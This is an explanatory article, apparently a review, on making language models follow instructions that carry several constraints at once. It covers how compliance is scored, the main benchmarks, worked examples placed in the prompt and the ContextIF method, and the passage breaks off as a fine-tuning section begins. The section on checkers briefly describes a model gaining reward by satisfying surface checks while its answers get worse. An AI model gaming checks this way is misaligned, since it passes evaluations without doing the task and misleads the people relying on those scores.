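# In-context examples, supervised fine-tuning and DPO as ways to improve compliance with complex instructions

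## Complex instructions and how compliance is scored

A complex instruction is a request with several constraints that must hold together. Suppose a shop wants an email to a customer whose parcel is late. It asks a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to write fewer than 60 words, without commas, in a warm tone, with the new delivery date of 14 March, and with "Thank you for your patience." as the last sentence. The model returns:

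> Dear Ms Okafor, I am so sorry that your parcel is late. It will now reach you on 14 March and I will watch it all the way to your door. Please write to me if that day does not suit you. Thank you for your patience.

The email has 47 words, a friendly tone, the right date and the right ending, but it also has a comma after the customer's name. If the shop banned commas because its mailing software splits text at them, it can't use the email, even though the email meets four of the five constraints.

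Language models often meet most of a detailed request but miss part of it. To reduce these failures, developers commonly put examples of good responses in the prompt (the text the model receives), train the model further on good responses, or train it on pairs of better and worse responses. How well a remedy appears to work depends a good deal on how compliance is scored, since the same responses can score 78% under one method and 33% under another.

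### Kinds of constraint

A constraint is one requirement that a response must meet. A hard constraint is one that a program can check. The email has four, because a few lines of code can count the words, look for commas, find the date and compare the last sentence. Warmth is a soft constraint, which a person or a second model has to judge. Soft constraints can outnumber hard ones. *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test called ComplexBench. In a sample of 200 ComplexBench instructions, programs could answer only 17% of the yes-or-no questions that make up the score.

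Wen and colleagues also sort instructions by how their constraints combine. In an *and* structure, all the constraints apply at once, as when a summary must use bullet points and stay within 100 words. A *chain* sets several tasks in order, each with its own constraints, such as giving the year the Mona Lisa was painted, then the background to its creation, then its influence. Later tasks may depend on the output of earlier ones. *Selection* makes the constraints depend on a condition. For example, a request might call for English if a painting shows an animal and Chinese if it does not. The Mona Lisa shows no animal, so a paragraph about it in English fails even if it is well written. *Nesting* puts one structure inside another, such as a selection within one branch of another selection.

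To see how often these structures turn up in practice, Wen and colleagues took 300 everyday and 300 professional instructions from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday instructions were fairly simple, but the professional ones included selection and nesting, which most tests leave out.

### Two ways to count

Take m instructions, where instruction i carries nᵢ constraints. Let sᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to instruction i meets its constraint j, and 0 if it does not. Then:

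Instruction-level accuracy = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

Constraint-level accuracy = (Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ) / (Σᵢ nᵢ)

The product Πⱼ sᵢⱼ equals 1 only if the response meets every constraint, so instruction-level accuracy is the share of instructions whose responses do so. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the responses meet. The email to Ms Okafor scores 0 at the instruction level and 4/5 at the constraint level.

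Suppose three instructions have three constraints each, and the responses meet 3, 2 and 2 of them. Constraint-level accuracy is 7/9, or 78%. Instruction-level accuracy is 1/3, or 33%, because only one response meets all three constraints. If both misses were in the same response, constraint-level accuracy would still be 78%, but instruction-level accuracy would be 2/3, or 67%.

The names of these measures vary between papers and are misleading. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) calls each constraint an "instruction", so its "prompt-level" accuracy is instruction-level accuracy as defined above, and its "instruction-level" accuracy is constraint-level accuracy. *FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls the same two measures "hard satisfaction rate" and "soft satisfaction rate", but these names don't refer to hard and soft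 constraints. Some later work, such as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), uses labels that match the formulas here.

If a model meets each constraint 90% of the time and its successes are independent, it meets all of five constraints only 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and all of ten only 35% of the time. Successes on real constraints are not independent, so the actual rates can be higher or lower.

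Missed constraints can cluster in the same responses. In Jiang and colleagues' results, GPT-4 met 72.3% of constraints when each instruction carried five. If misses were independent, about 20% of responses (0.723⁵) would have met all five, but 61.9% did. Some instructions are harder than others, and a response that misreads the request is likely to miss several constraints. Part of the gap may come from the scoring. The figures average over categories of unequal difficulty, and for open-ended instructions GPT-4 judged all five constraints in a single call, which could have made its verdicts more alike.

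Constraints can also interfere with each other. In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) measured how often six models met each of a set of hard constraints when it was given alone. They multiplied those rates to estimate the share of responses that would meet every constraint, then compared the estimate with the actual share. It was off by 0.21 on average at five constraints and by 0.34 at ten. When they instead multiplied rates measured with the other constraints present, the error fell to 0.04 and 0.02. So the constraints behaved almost independently once they were given together, but the rates for constraints given alone were poor predictors of the rates when others were present. In the most extreme case, from a companion test on code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to a line-length limit 97% of the time when it was the only style rule and 2% of the time when there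 were five others.

No fixed formula converts constraint-level accuracy into response-level accuracy, so a paper that reports only the first does not show how often a response meets every constraint.

### Four tests

IFEval, the test from Zhou and colleagues' paper, is the usual starting point. It has 541 prompts, each with one or more hard constraints drawn from 25 types, including word counts, forbidden words, all-lowercase text, a set number of bullet points and a fixed closing phrase. All four hard constraints in the parcel email would fit the test. The researchers added one to three random constraints to simple requests, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and vary the wording, and then edited every prompt by hand.

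The prompts contain 834 constraints, or about 1.5 each, so IFEval does little to test combinations of constraints, and its two accuracies stay close. *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, met every constraint in 380 of 541 prompts (70%) and met 647 of the 834 constraints overall (78%).

IFEval also has a strict and a loose score. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as written, so it can fail a response over a trivial detail. For example, if an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts those words in bold, the formatting marks can make a simple text comparison fail. Loose scoring checks eight versions of the response, made by removing the asterisks, the first line (often "Sure, here it is:"), the last line, any combination of these, or nothing. The response passes if any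 version does. This lets through some responses that should fail, since one that exceeds its word limit may fit once its first line is removed, and Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one. In November 2023, GPT-4 got 76.9% of instructions fully right under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring.

FollowBench raises the difficulty one constraint at a time. A request for five films becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990, and so on up to five added constraints. Its 820 instructions cover content, situation, style, format and following patterns set by examples, as well as mixtures of these. Programs check the closed-ended instructions and GPT-4 judges the rest. As constraints rose from one to five, GPT-4's own instruction-level accuracy fell from 84.7% to 61.9%, and that of ChatGLM3-6B, a much smaller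 model, fell from 60.9% to 21.4%. Jiang and colleagues also counted how many consecutive levels a model could pass, starting from the easiest, and GPT-4 averaged 3.3. All of these models date from 2023, so the drop in accuracy as constraints are added is now of more interest than the scores themselves.

ComplexBench, with 1,150 instructions and 5,306 yes-or-no questions, is the benchmark built to test composition. Its score is constraint-level accuracy with an extra rule for dependencies. A response that fails the first task in a chain also fails every question about the later tasks, and one that takes the wrong branch of a selection fails every question about the right branch. A version of GPT-4 from late 2023 scored 0.881 on *and* instructions, 0.766 on chains, 0.765 on selections and 0.675 on instructions that combined chains and selections. The rule causes some of that decline, because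 one early failure cancels later successes. However, it also brings the scores closer to human preferences, raising agreement on which of two responses is better from 57.4% to 61.4%.

A stricter test in the same paper varied the condition in a selection so that different branches became correct, and gave credit only if the model handled every version. GPT-4 scored 14.9% on nested selections. Breaking the instructions into steps by hand and giving them to the older GPT-3.5 one at a time lowered its overall score from 0.682 to 0.652, perhaps because errors in early steps carried over into later ones.

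*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to conversations. It has 4,501 conversations of three turns each, in English and seven other languages. All 14 models tested did worse with each turn. The average accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview dropped from 87.7% at the first turn to 70.7% at the third. Error rates were generally higher in Hindi, Russian and Chinese.

That drop has since shrunk for the best models, at least over short conversations. In *CAPITU* (2026), a three-turn test in Brazilian Portuguese in which constraints accumulate, Gemini 3 Pro Preview still scored 96% at the third turn, while the open model Qwen3-235B fell from 92% to 68%. When constraints accumulate over turns, it is hard to tell whether a model has forgotten the early ones or has too many to satisfy. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the conversation and the number of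 constraints separately. Compliance fell as constraints were added. Between four and ten turns, length had no detectable effect, and models met constraints from the opening turn as often as recent ones.

### Where checkers go wrong

A checker is the program or model that decides whether a response meets a constraint. Programs return the same verdict every time, but they check only the surface of the text. A two-sentence email reading "14 March. Thank you for your patience." passes all four hard constraints in the shop's request, even though it does not mention a parcel. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, point out that IFEval leaves the underlying task out of its score. This matters more when developers reuse the checks as a training signal, because a model can then gain reward by satisfying the checks while its answers to the request get worse.

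Model judges can assess tone and content, but they count badly. On ComplexBench questions that rules can check, a GPT-4 judge agreed with people 82% of the time. Agreement rose to 95% when GPT-4 only picked out the relevant passage and a program checked it. Judges' errors also tend to inflate scores. With five hard constraints per instruction, Harada and colleagues found an instruction-level accuracy of 0.574 by program and 0.815 by a GPT-4o judge. With more constraints, accuracy was 0.213 by program and 0.657 by the judge, so the judge's scores hide most of the decline.

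No program can check soft constraints, and people disagree about whether a response meets them. FollowBench's judge matched the majority view of three experts in 88% of 100 cases, slightly above the 85% agreement among the experts. The judge's prompt showed how the instruction had been built up one constraint at a time, and without that history its agreement with the majority fell to 79%.

The choice of judge also affects scores. When Xu and colleagues had three models mark identical responses, a tested model's score moved by 7.1 points on average. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, so comparing models under one judge is fairly safe, much more so than comparing scores across papers. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-4 versions that several of these tests specify, and *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following* (2026)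 uses a small GPT-5.4 model instead on both FollowBench and ComplexBench. A FollowBench score from 2026 may therefore not be on the same scale as one from 2023.

### Scores of current models

The best models now score close to the maximum on IFEval. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports instruction-level accuracies of 81.3% for GPT-4o, 87.2% for GPT-4.1 and 93.5% for GPT-5. The score tracker LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, at 95.0% in June 2026. Singhal and colleagues also selected the 148 prompts that GPT-4o failed at least once in 20 attempts. On these, GPT-4o scored 39.9%, GPT-4.1 58.1% and GPT-5 82.4%. Selecting prompts this way lowers GPT-4o's score by design, but GPT-5's lower score suggests that part of the test is still difficult.

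A model can score high on IFEval and still do poorly on less familiar constraints. *STAIF* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 87.8% on IFEval but 38.7% on IFBench, a newer test with 58 other constraint types. However, the best IFBench score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page is now 83.3%, from Grok 4.3.

ComplexIF, from November 2026, is harder still. Each hard-constraint task has one to three constraints spread over four to ten user turns, and the benchmark includes only tasks that a strong model solved at least once in eight tries. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 48.4% of these tasks fully right, and the average across models was 25.1%. The average pass rate was 33.4% for tasks with one constraint, 20.5% for tasks with two, and 12.5% for tasks with three.

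Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the soft-constraint tasks with 76.5%. It had written those tasks, supplied the trial answers and served as one of the three judges, any of which may have favoured it. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements in these tasks, but tasks averaged nearly seven requirements each, so occasional misses left many tasks with at least one unmet.

Goldstein and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on drafting documents and scored them by the weighted share of constraints they met. When each constraint applied to one section of an outline, Kimi K3 scored 0.95, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.94 and Claude Fable 5 0.88. When the constraints applied to the whole document, the same models scored 0.84, 0.66 and 0.65, even though there were far fewer constraints. The judge was imprecise, with an F1 score (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 against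 human markers. But its errors can't easily explain a drop as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 hard constraints at once. By 80 constraints, the share of fully correct essays was effectively zero for all five. If constraints are independent, even a model that meets each one 95% of the time would meet all 80 less than 2% of the time.

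### Three ways to raise compliance

In-context learning adds examples of requests and good responses to the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output), so it needs no training run, only a handful of examples that show the relevant constraints.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further, changing its weights to make given target responses more probable. It needs complex instructions, often thousands of them, each paired with a response that meets the constraints. A stronger "teacher" model commonly writes or corrects those responses.

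Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also changes the model's weights, by raising the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. It needs preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same instruction with the better one marked. A checker can pick the better response by counting how many constraints each one meets.

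## Examples placed in the prompt

Suppose the shop puts a worked example in front of its request. In the example, a hotel asks for a warm message to a guest whose room is not ready, in fewer than 60 words, without commas, with the time 3 pm, and with "We are glad you are here." as the last sentence. This response follows:

> Hello Mr Lindqvist. I am so sorry that your room is not ready. It will be yours at 3 pm and there is fresh coffee in the lobby while you wait. We are glad you are here.

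The email to Ms Okafor failed because the model put a comma after her name. The greeting in the hotel message has no comma, so the model no longer has to infer how "without commas" applies to the first line of a letter.

### How an example changes the output

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, which depends on its weights θ and on all the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to an instruction x is the product of these steps:

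p(y | x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

If examples E come before the instruction, the formula becomes:

p(y | E, x) = Πₜ p(yₜ | E, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

The weights θ are the same in both. Only the text that enters the calculation is different.

The examples influence each new token through attention, the part of the model that draws information from earlier text. At each step the model computes a vector q, compares it with a vector k for every earlier token, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

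attention weights = softmax(q·k / √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the prediction. After writing "Hello Ms Okafor", the model can draw on the matching point in the hotel message, where a full stop follows the name. This can make a full stop more likely than a comma.

Examples in the prompt don't change the model, so they affect only the requests that include them. The model has to process the extra text in each of those requests.

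"Controlled in-context learning" describes any set-up in which someone chooses or writes examples to show the relevant constraints, not one specific algorithm. The experimenter can decide which constraints an example shows, whether its response meets them, how many examples to include and in what order. Examples can go before the request, after a list of constraints or in earlier turns of a conversation. Two experiments with "examples in the prompt" may therefore have little in common.

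### Stating a constraint and showing it

InstructCTG, an early method from Zhou, Jiang and colleagues' *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions* (2023), combines examples in the prompt with fine-tuning that teaches the model to use them. Its base model was T0-11B, which has 11 billion weights and had already been trained on instructions.

To get training data, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues worked backwards from existing sentences. For instance, a 13-word sentence from the web becomes the target response for "Write something that has 10 to 15 words." They produced a million pairs for each of five kinds of constraint (keywords, grammar, meaning, style and length) and another million that combined two to five constraints. Half of the training cases included five randomly chosen examples of the same constraint or combination of constraints, while the other half had only the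 description.

The examples added at most 0.7 percentage points on constraints from the training data. They helped more with constraints kept out of training. Adding five examples to a description raised the success rate from 79.8% to 83.4% for political slant, and from 83.1% to 87.3% for humour and politeness. A model fine-tuned on those constraints scored 84.7% and 88.1% respectively, at most 1.3 points higher.

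The descriptions mattered more than the examples. When the researchers replaced the descriptions with raw constraint codes, success on the new constraints fell to 67.7% and 65.1%. A version with no training on length met length limits 82% of the time without examples and 88% with five, compared with 65% for the original T0-11B. Training on other constraints therefore added 17 percentage points, and the examples added another 6. After trying one, two, five and ten examples, the researchers chose five as a good balance between performance and cost. Most of these tests asked for short texts under a single constraint, which makes them very different from the shop's email.

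In *MulDimIF*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ready-made models on instructions with up to eight hard constraints, presented in three patterns. In the listing pattern, the constraints follow the question as numbered rules. In the incorporation pattern, they are part of the running text. The example pattern puts three questions with answers before the request, all with the same types of constraint. The request still states its constraints in words, so this pattern tests the effect of adding examples to a description.

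The test has 400 instructions in each pattern. On average, the 18 models gave fully correct responses to 63.1% of instructions in the example pattern, 57.2% in the listing pattern and 52.2% in the incorporation pattern. The example pattern scored highest for 16 of them. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Haiku, which scored 44.3% with examples and 53.5% with a list, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

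The advantage of about six points over a plain list is a rough estimate. Ye and colleagues randomly assigned each instruction to one of three patterns instead of running it in all three, so part of the gap may come from differences between the instructions. The examples also did not always match the question well. In one published sample, all three example answers are in English with every word capitalised, while the question asks for Traditional Chinese characters.

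The number of constraints made a much larger difference than the pattern. Average accuracy fell from 80.8% for instructions with one category of constraint to 36.8% for those with four. Training also made a larger difference than the pattern. Ye and colleagues trained several models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to one prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, accuracy rose from 40.3% to 89.0% on the example pattern and from 36.0% to 91.0% on the listing pattern, so the model no longer did better with examples. The training instructions came from the same generator as the test, which inflates these figures. On IFEval, the same model's strict instruction-level accuracy rose less, from 70.8% to 79.1%.

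### Earlier replies as examples

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies are part of the prompt, so they work as examples even if no one intended them to. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) measures this effect with a test called VerIFY, which uses three versions of conversations up to 50 turns long. In the first, the earlier replies are edited so that they all meet a constraint. In the second, they are edited so that they all break it, and in the third they are left unchanged. Each conversation ends with a new question, and a checker tests whether the response meets the constraint.

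In some conversations, only the examples showed the constraint, which isolates their effect. The table gives compliance with style constraints, such as starting every response with "Indeed", at the end of 50-turn conversations.

| Model | Constraint stated at the start, replies unedited | Constraint never stated, replies compliant | Constraint stated at the start, replies compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
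| Gemma 7B | 4.6% | 52.3% | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 41.5% | 25.4% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.2% | 56.2% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.7% | 57.7% | 88.5% |

Three of the four models complied better when the context contained 49 compliant replies but no instruction than when it contained an instruction from 49 turns earlier but no compliant replies. All four complied best when it contained both the instruction and the compliant replies.

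Examples did not improve compliance with the other constraints, most of which were prohibitions, such as never using the letter "q". When the prompt did not state the instruction, the four models met these constraints about 60% of the time, whether the earlier replies were compliant or unedited. This is expected, because a reply that avoids "q" on purpose looks the same as one that happens not to need it. The hotel message would have a similar weakness if the prompt did not also say "without commas".

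Bad examples reduce compliance even when the instruction is clear. Robinette and colleagues also tested repeating the instruction in every user turn. At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B complied 85.4% of the time when the earlier replies were compliant, 60.7% when they were unedited and 31.4% when they broke the constraint.

That suggests correcting a bad reply before the model can imitate it. To test this, the researchers inserted one non-compliant reply five turns before the final question and compared ways of recovering. In one method, a language model rewrites any non-compliant reply, and the new version replaces the original in the conversation history. Another method leaves the history unchanged and repeats the instruction in the next user turn. A combined method explains the mistake, gives a corrected reply and repeats the instruction. The figures are averages over conversations of 10, 25 and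 50 turns.

| Model | No repair | Reply rewritten in the history | Instruction repeated | Explanation, corrected reply and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.7% | 63.6% | 63.3% | 53.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 46.4% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7% | 61.2% | 65.4% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.0% | 80.4% | 84.3% | 84.8% |

Repeating the instruction worked clearly better than correcting the example for three models and about equally well for Gemma 7B. One likely reason is that these conversations already contained many compliant replies, so one more added little. The paper's headline improvement of 79% is the relative gain for Gemma 2 27B from a different method, which changes the attention calculation to give the instruction a fixed share of the weight. The same change made Gemma 7B worse.

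The combined method left Gemma 7B slightly below where it started. Robinette and colleagues attribute this to the prohibitions. A prompt that repeats a forbidden word makes a small model more likely to use it. For such constraints, it is probably safer to show only compliant text.

### Examples that include reasoning

Many prompts ask the model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain of thought. It helps with mathematics, but *When Thinking Fails* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) found that it usually lowers compliance with instructions. With chain of thought, 13 of 14 models did worse on IFEval and all 14 did worse on ComplexBench. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. These figures are constraint-level accuracies, with loose scoring on IFEval.

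Li and colleagues read more than 1,500 cases to see where reasoning affected compliance. Reasoning helped with structure, such as valid JSON, and with unusual wording requirements, such as using the letter "q" six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then failed to meet a simple limit, or added an explanation or translation that broke a constraint.

They also measured the model's attention to the constraints by averaging, for each token of the answer, the attention weights on the words that state the constraints. This average was usually lower when the model had reasoned first. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, it dropped more when reasoning reduced compliance than when reasoning increased compliance. This fits the idea that reasoning draws attention away from the constraints, but the correlation does not show that lower attention caused the failures.

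One attempted remedy was to add examples to the prompt, four for IFEval and three for ComplexBench. The examples were typical failures of chain-of-thought prompting, corrected by hand until the response met every constraint. Each contained an instruction, the corrected reasoning and the corrected answer.

Comparing the result with that of the chain-of-thought prompt shows what the examples add when the model already reasons, while comparing it with that of the plain prompt shows whether reasoning and examples together help at all.

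| Model | IFEval: plain | IFEval: chain of thought | IFEval: with examples | ComplexBench: plain | ComplexBench: chain of thought | ComplexBench: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 67.5 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 69.8 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 71.1 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 66.8 | 60.2 | 66.8 |
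| Llama 3 8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 55.8 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 60.4 | 58.3 | 58.2 |

Of the 13 models with IFEval figures, six scored higher with examples of step-by-step reasoning than with chain of thought alone, but only two scored higher than with the plain prompt. With examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about eight points higher than with chain of thought alone and slightly higher than with the plain prompt. Llama 3.1 70B scored 33 points lower than with chain of thought alone and 41 points lower than with the plain prompt. This evidence suggests that developers who want compliance would usually do better to drop the request for step-by-step reasoning than to add examples of it.

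Li and colleagues describe the gains as modest and offer two reasons. The examples were long, so only a few fitted in the prompt, and they came from the outputs of particular models, so they may not have suited others. Neither reason explains very well why the Llama models' scores collapsed on IFEval. With three examples on ComplexBench, Llama 3.1 70B regained everything it had lost with chain of thought, so it can use examples of this type. A more likely cause is something specific to the four IFEval examples. The model may have copied features of the examples that broke the new constraints, or laid out its reasoning and answer in a way that the scoring did not handle, but these are guesses.

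These figures come from an early version of the paper, which covers 15 models. For the version published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models and again found that reasoning lowered compliance. They recommend deciding case by case whether the model should reason, preferably with a small trained classifier. On IFEval, this approach brought Llama 3.1 70B back up to 83.2%, slightly below its score without reasoning.

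### An example written for each request

A fixed set of examples can't match every request. The hotel message suits the shop's email but would be little help with a four-column table in Portuguese. *ContextIF* (Zhong, Yao and He, 2026) trains a model to write a new example for each request.

The method uses two copies of the same base model. One copy, the generator, writes the example, and the other, the actor, answers the request. Only the generator's weights change in training. For each request:

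1. The generator reads the request and writes a summary of its constraints.
2. It makes up a parallel question, which has a different subject but the same kinds of constraint.
3. It answers that question in a way that meets the constraints.
4. The actor receives the summary, the example and the original request, and writes the response.

For the shop's email, the generator might list the five constraints and then write something like the hotel request and its message. The generator's prompt contains four worked examples of this task, so the method uses in-context learning twice.

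Training uses two rewards. The format reward is 1 if the summary, question and answer all appear in the right order with the right labels, and 0 otherwise. The constraint reward runs from 0 to 3. A larger model, LLaMA3-70B-Instruct, acts as the judge and gives one point for each of three things:

- The summary covers all the constraints in the request.
- The new question has a parallel set of constraints.
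- The answer meets every constraint in the new question.

The total for one attempt is therefore between 0 and 4.

The generator then learns through GRPO. It writes a group of attempts for the same request, and each attempt i with reward rᵢ gets an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ is the group's average reward, σ is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four attempts earn 4, 3, 3 and 2 points, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the first attempt more probable and the last one less probable. Two other terms limit the size of each update and how far the generator can drift from the original model.

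The training set is 4,000 requests without reference answers. The reward depends only on the example, not on the actor's response. Zhong and colleagues assume that a good example leads to a good response, and test this only afterwards, on the benchmarks.

### How much of the gain comes from training

Zhong and colleagues compared ContextIF with simpler ways of supplying context to the same actor, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. The IFEval column below averages instruction-level and constraint-level accuracy, each under strict and loose scoring. The FollowBench column is constraint-level accuracy, and the Multi-IF column is accuracy at the third turn. The LiveBench column covers the instruction-following tasks from LiveBench, a benchmark that limits the chance that models saw its questions in training.

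| Context given to the actor | IFEval | FollowBench | Multi-IF | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.11 | 62.90 | 43.92 | 46.70 |
| A better prompt, no example | 77.72 | 63.12 | 46.25 | 48.40 |
| Randomly selected examples | 76.97 | 60.43 | 42.21 | 43.70 |
| Written by the untrained model | 80.97 | 65.25 | 49.63 | 50.50 |
| Written by a generator fine-tuned on 400 cases | 80.34 | 64.37 | 49.43 | 50.30 |
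| Written by GPT-4o | 82.77 | 67.38 | 52.13 | 57.40 |
| Written by ContextIF | 83.35 | 69.37 | 53.51 | 59.90 |

Random examples were worse than no examples on all four tests, which suggests that examples help only if they show the right constraints.

On IFEval, ContextIF scored 6.24 points higher than the bare model. The untrained model achieved about 60% of that gain (3.86 points) when it wrote its own context, and about 90% when GPT-4o wrote the context. Training contributed more on LiveBench, where ContextIF gained 13.2 points, while the untrained model gained only 3.8 with its own context and 10.7 with GPT-4o's.

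Supervised fine-tuning on 400 curated cases made the generator slightly worse than it was without training. Zhong and colleagues say it overfitted to certain types of constraint and wrote poorer examples. This is weak evidence against supervised training for the task, because 400 cases is a small training set compared with the 4,000 requests ContextIF used.

Removing any one part of the reward lowered the IFEval average from 83.35. It fell to 78.50 without the point for a correct answer and to 79.22 without the point for the summary. The drop was smaller without the format reward (81.13) or the point for a parallel question (81.15). The model scored 80.97 with no training, so in the first two cases reinforcement learning made the context worse than leaving the generator untrained.

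The actor always received the summary and the example together, so these comparisons cannot show how much of the benefit comes from the worked example and how much from the summary's clear list of constraints. In the experiments with InstructCTG and VerIFY, much of the benefit came from verbal instructions, which suggests that the list could account for a good part of it here.

The choice of judge made little difference. With Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct in place of the Llama judge, the IFEval average was 83.38.

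### ContextIF compared with fine-tuned models

Zhong and colleagues compared ContextIF with four other methods, which train the same base model with SFT, DPO or both. ContextIF averaged 83.35 on IFEval, SPaR 83.11, UltraIF 81.20, Conifer 80.83 and AutoIF 80.34. SPaR, the only one close to ContextIF, uses both SFT and DPO.

| Test | SPaR | ContextIF |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instruction level, strict | 79.11 | 77.07 |
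| IFEval, constraint level, strict | 85.13 | 84.05 |
| IFEval, instruction level, loose | 81.15 | 83.54 |
| IFEval, constraint level, loose | 87.05 | 88.72 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 51.32 | 53.51 |
| FollowBench | 68.80 | 69.37 |
| LiveBench | 49.80 | 59.90 |

SPaR scored higher on both strict measures and ContextIF on both loose ones. At the instruction level, ContextIF gained 6.5 points from loose scoring and SPaR only 2. ContextIF's responses must therefore have failed more often on the small details that loose scoring forgives. If a program will process the response, as in the shop's case, the strict score is more relevant, which favors the fine-tuned model.

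The clearest result in ContextIF's favour is its ten-point lead on LiveBench, but that lead shrank to one point on a second base model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, where ContextIF scored 54.7 and SPaR 53.7. ContextIF had a clearer advantage on IFEval with Mistral, leading on all four measures and by almost five points at the strict instruction level (61.30 against 56.56). ContextIF had the higher overall result on both models, but the size of its advantage on a given test varied widely. Both are small models from 2023 and 2024, which had more room to improve on these tests than current models do.

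To test how the methods handle constraint types missing from the training data, researchers removed length and keyword constraints from the training sets of ContextIF and SPaR, then evaluated both on IFEval. ContextIF scored 80 on length and 83 on keywords, eight points above SPaR on each. It also led on constraint types that stayed in the training data, by ten points on content and three on format.

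The two types were not entirely new to ContextIF, though. The standard prompt for its generator contains four worked examples. One is a request for a five-sentence story containing certain words, and another requires a word to appear at least three times. If this experiment used the same prompt, every request included examples of length and keyword constraints. In that case, the result shows that an example in the prompt can make up for missing training data, which is a weaker claim than generalisation to unseen constraints.

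Fine-tuning on constraints can damage other abilities. Zhong and colleagues tested for this using benchmarks of knowledge (MMLU), reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). The base model averaged 69.18. A version of SPaR with only supervised fine-tuning scored slightly lower on every test and averaged 68.63. ContextIF averaged 70.48, with gains of 0.8 to 1.7 points.

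ContextIF unsurprisingly avoided losses, because its actor's weights never change. The gains are harder to interpret. If the actor gave the answers, any improvement must have come from the text added to its prompt. The paper's suggestion that learning to write examples improves the model's reasoning can't explain such an improvement, because the actor wasn't trained. The differences are also small. A gain of 1.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 problems, is about two problems.

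### What the method costs

ContextIF leaves the answering model unchanged but trains the generator with reinforcement learning, in which a 70-billion-parameter judge scores every attempt. Zhong and colleagues point out that this takes 4,000 requests without reference answers, while SPaR uses more than 50,000 synthetic samples. Using less data doesn't necessarily reduce computation by as much, because each of the 4,000 requests requires a group of scored attempts.

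They also used GRPO to train the answering model itself, LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, to answer directly, with the same 4,000 requests and the same judge. It averaged 80.74 on IFEval, against 83.35 for ContextIF, and lost 0.1 to 0.3 points on each of the four general tests. The researchers describe the two runs as matched in compute and reward, but the rewards can't have been quite identical, because a direct answer contains no constraint summary or parallel question to score.

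More importantly, the two systems are matched only in training. In use, the directly trained model answers straight away, whereas ContextIF first writes a summary, a question and a complete answer to it. If the example is about as long as the response, ContextIF generates at least twice as much text. The actor must also process a longer prompt, and the operator must run separate weights for the generator and the actor. The directly trained model scores 80.74, almost the same as the 80.97 that the original model reached with context it wrote itself. That approach requires generating extra text but no training.

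The paper rates ContextIF's inference latency as "fixed" and SPaR's as "high", on the grounds that SPaR refines its responses over several turns. But the paper itself describes this refinement as a way to produce training pairs. The SPaR model in the comparison is the base model fine-tuned on SPaR's published data, and it can answer in one turn, so it should be faster than ContextIF.

Generating new examples for each request makes most sense when the constraints change from one request to the next, or when a developer can't change the answering model's weights. Zhong and colleagues did not test a trained generator with a different answering model, but their results with context written by GPT-4o show that one model can write useful examples for another. A shop that sends the same kind of email every day can avoid this extra work by writing one good example, checking by hand that it contains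 no commas, and using it every time.

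## Supervised fine-tuning on constraint data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) builds compliance into the model's weights, so after training the shop can send its request without a worked example.

### What the loss rewards

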